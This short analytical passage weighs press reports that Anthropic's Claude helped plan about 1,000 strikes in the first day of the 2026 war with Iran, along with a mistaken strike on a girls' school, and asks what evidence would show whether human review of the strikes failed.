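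Public reports from the 2026 war with Iran give little evidence of how well people reviewed strikes. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long each attack was reviewed, since many teams could have worked at once and planned attacks in advance. NOTUS also reports that the US mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike drew attention to the military's use of AI, but the report does not establish that AI chose the target. To find out whether human judgment failed, an investigator would need to know what the approving officer saw, how old the data was, how long the officer had to decide, and how many other proposed strikes officers refused that day.
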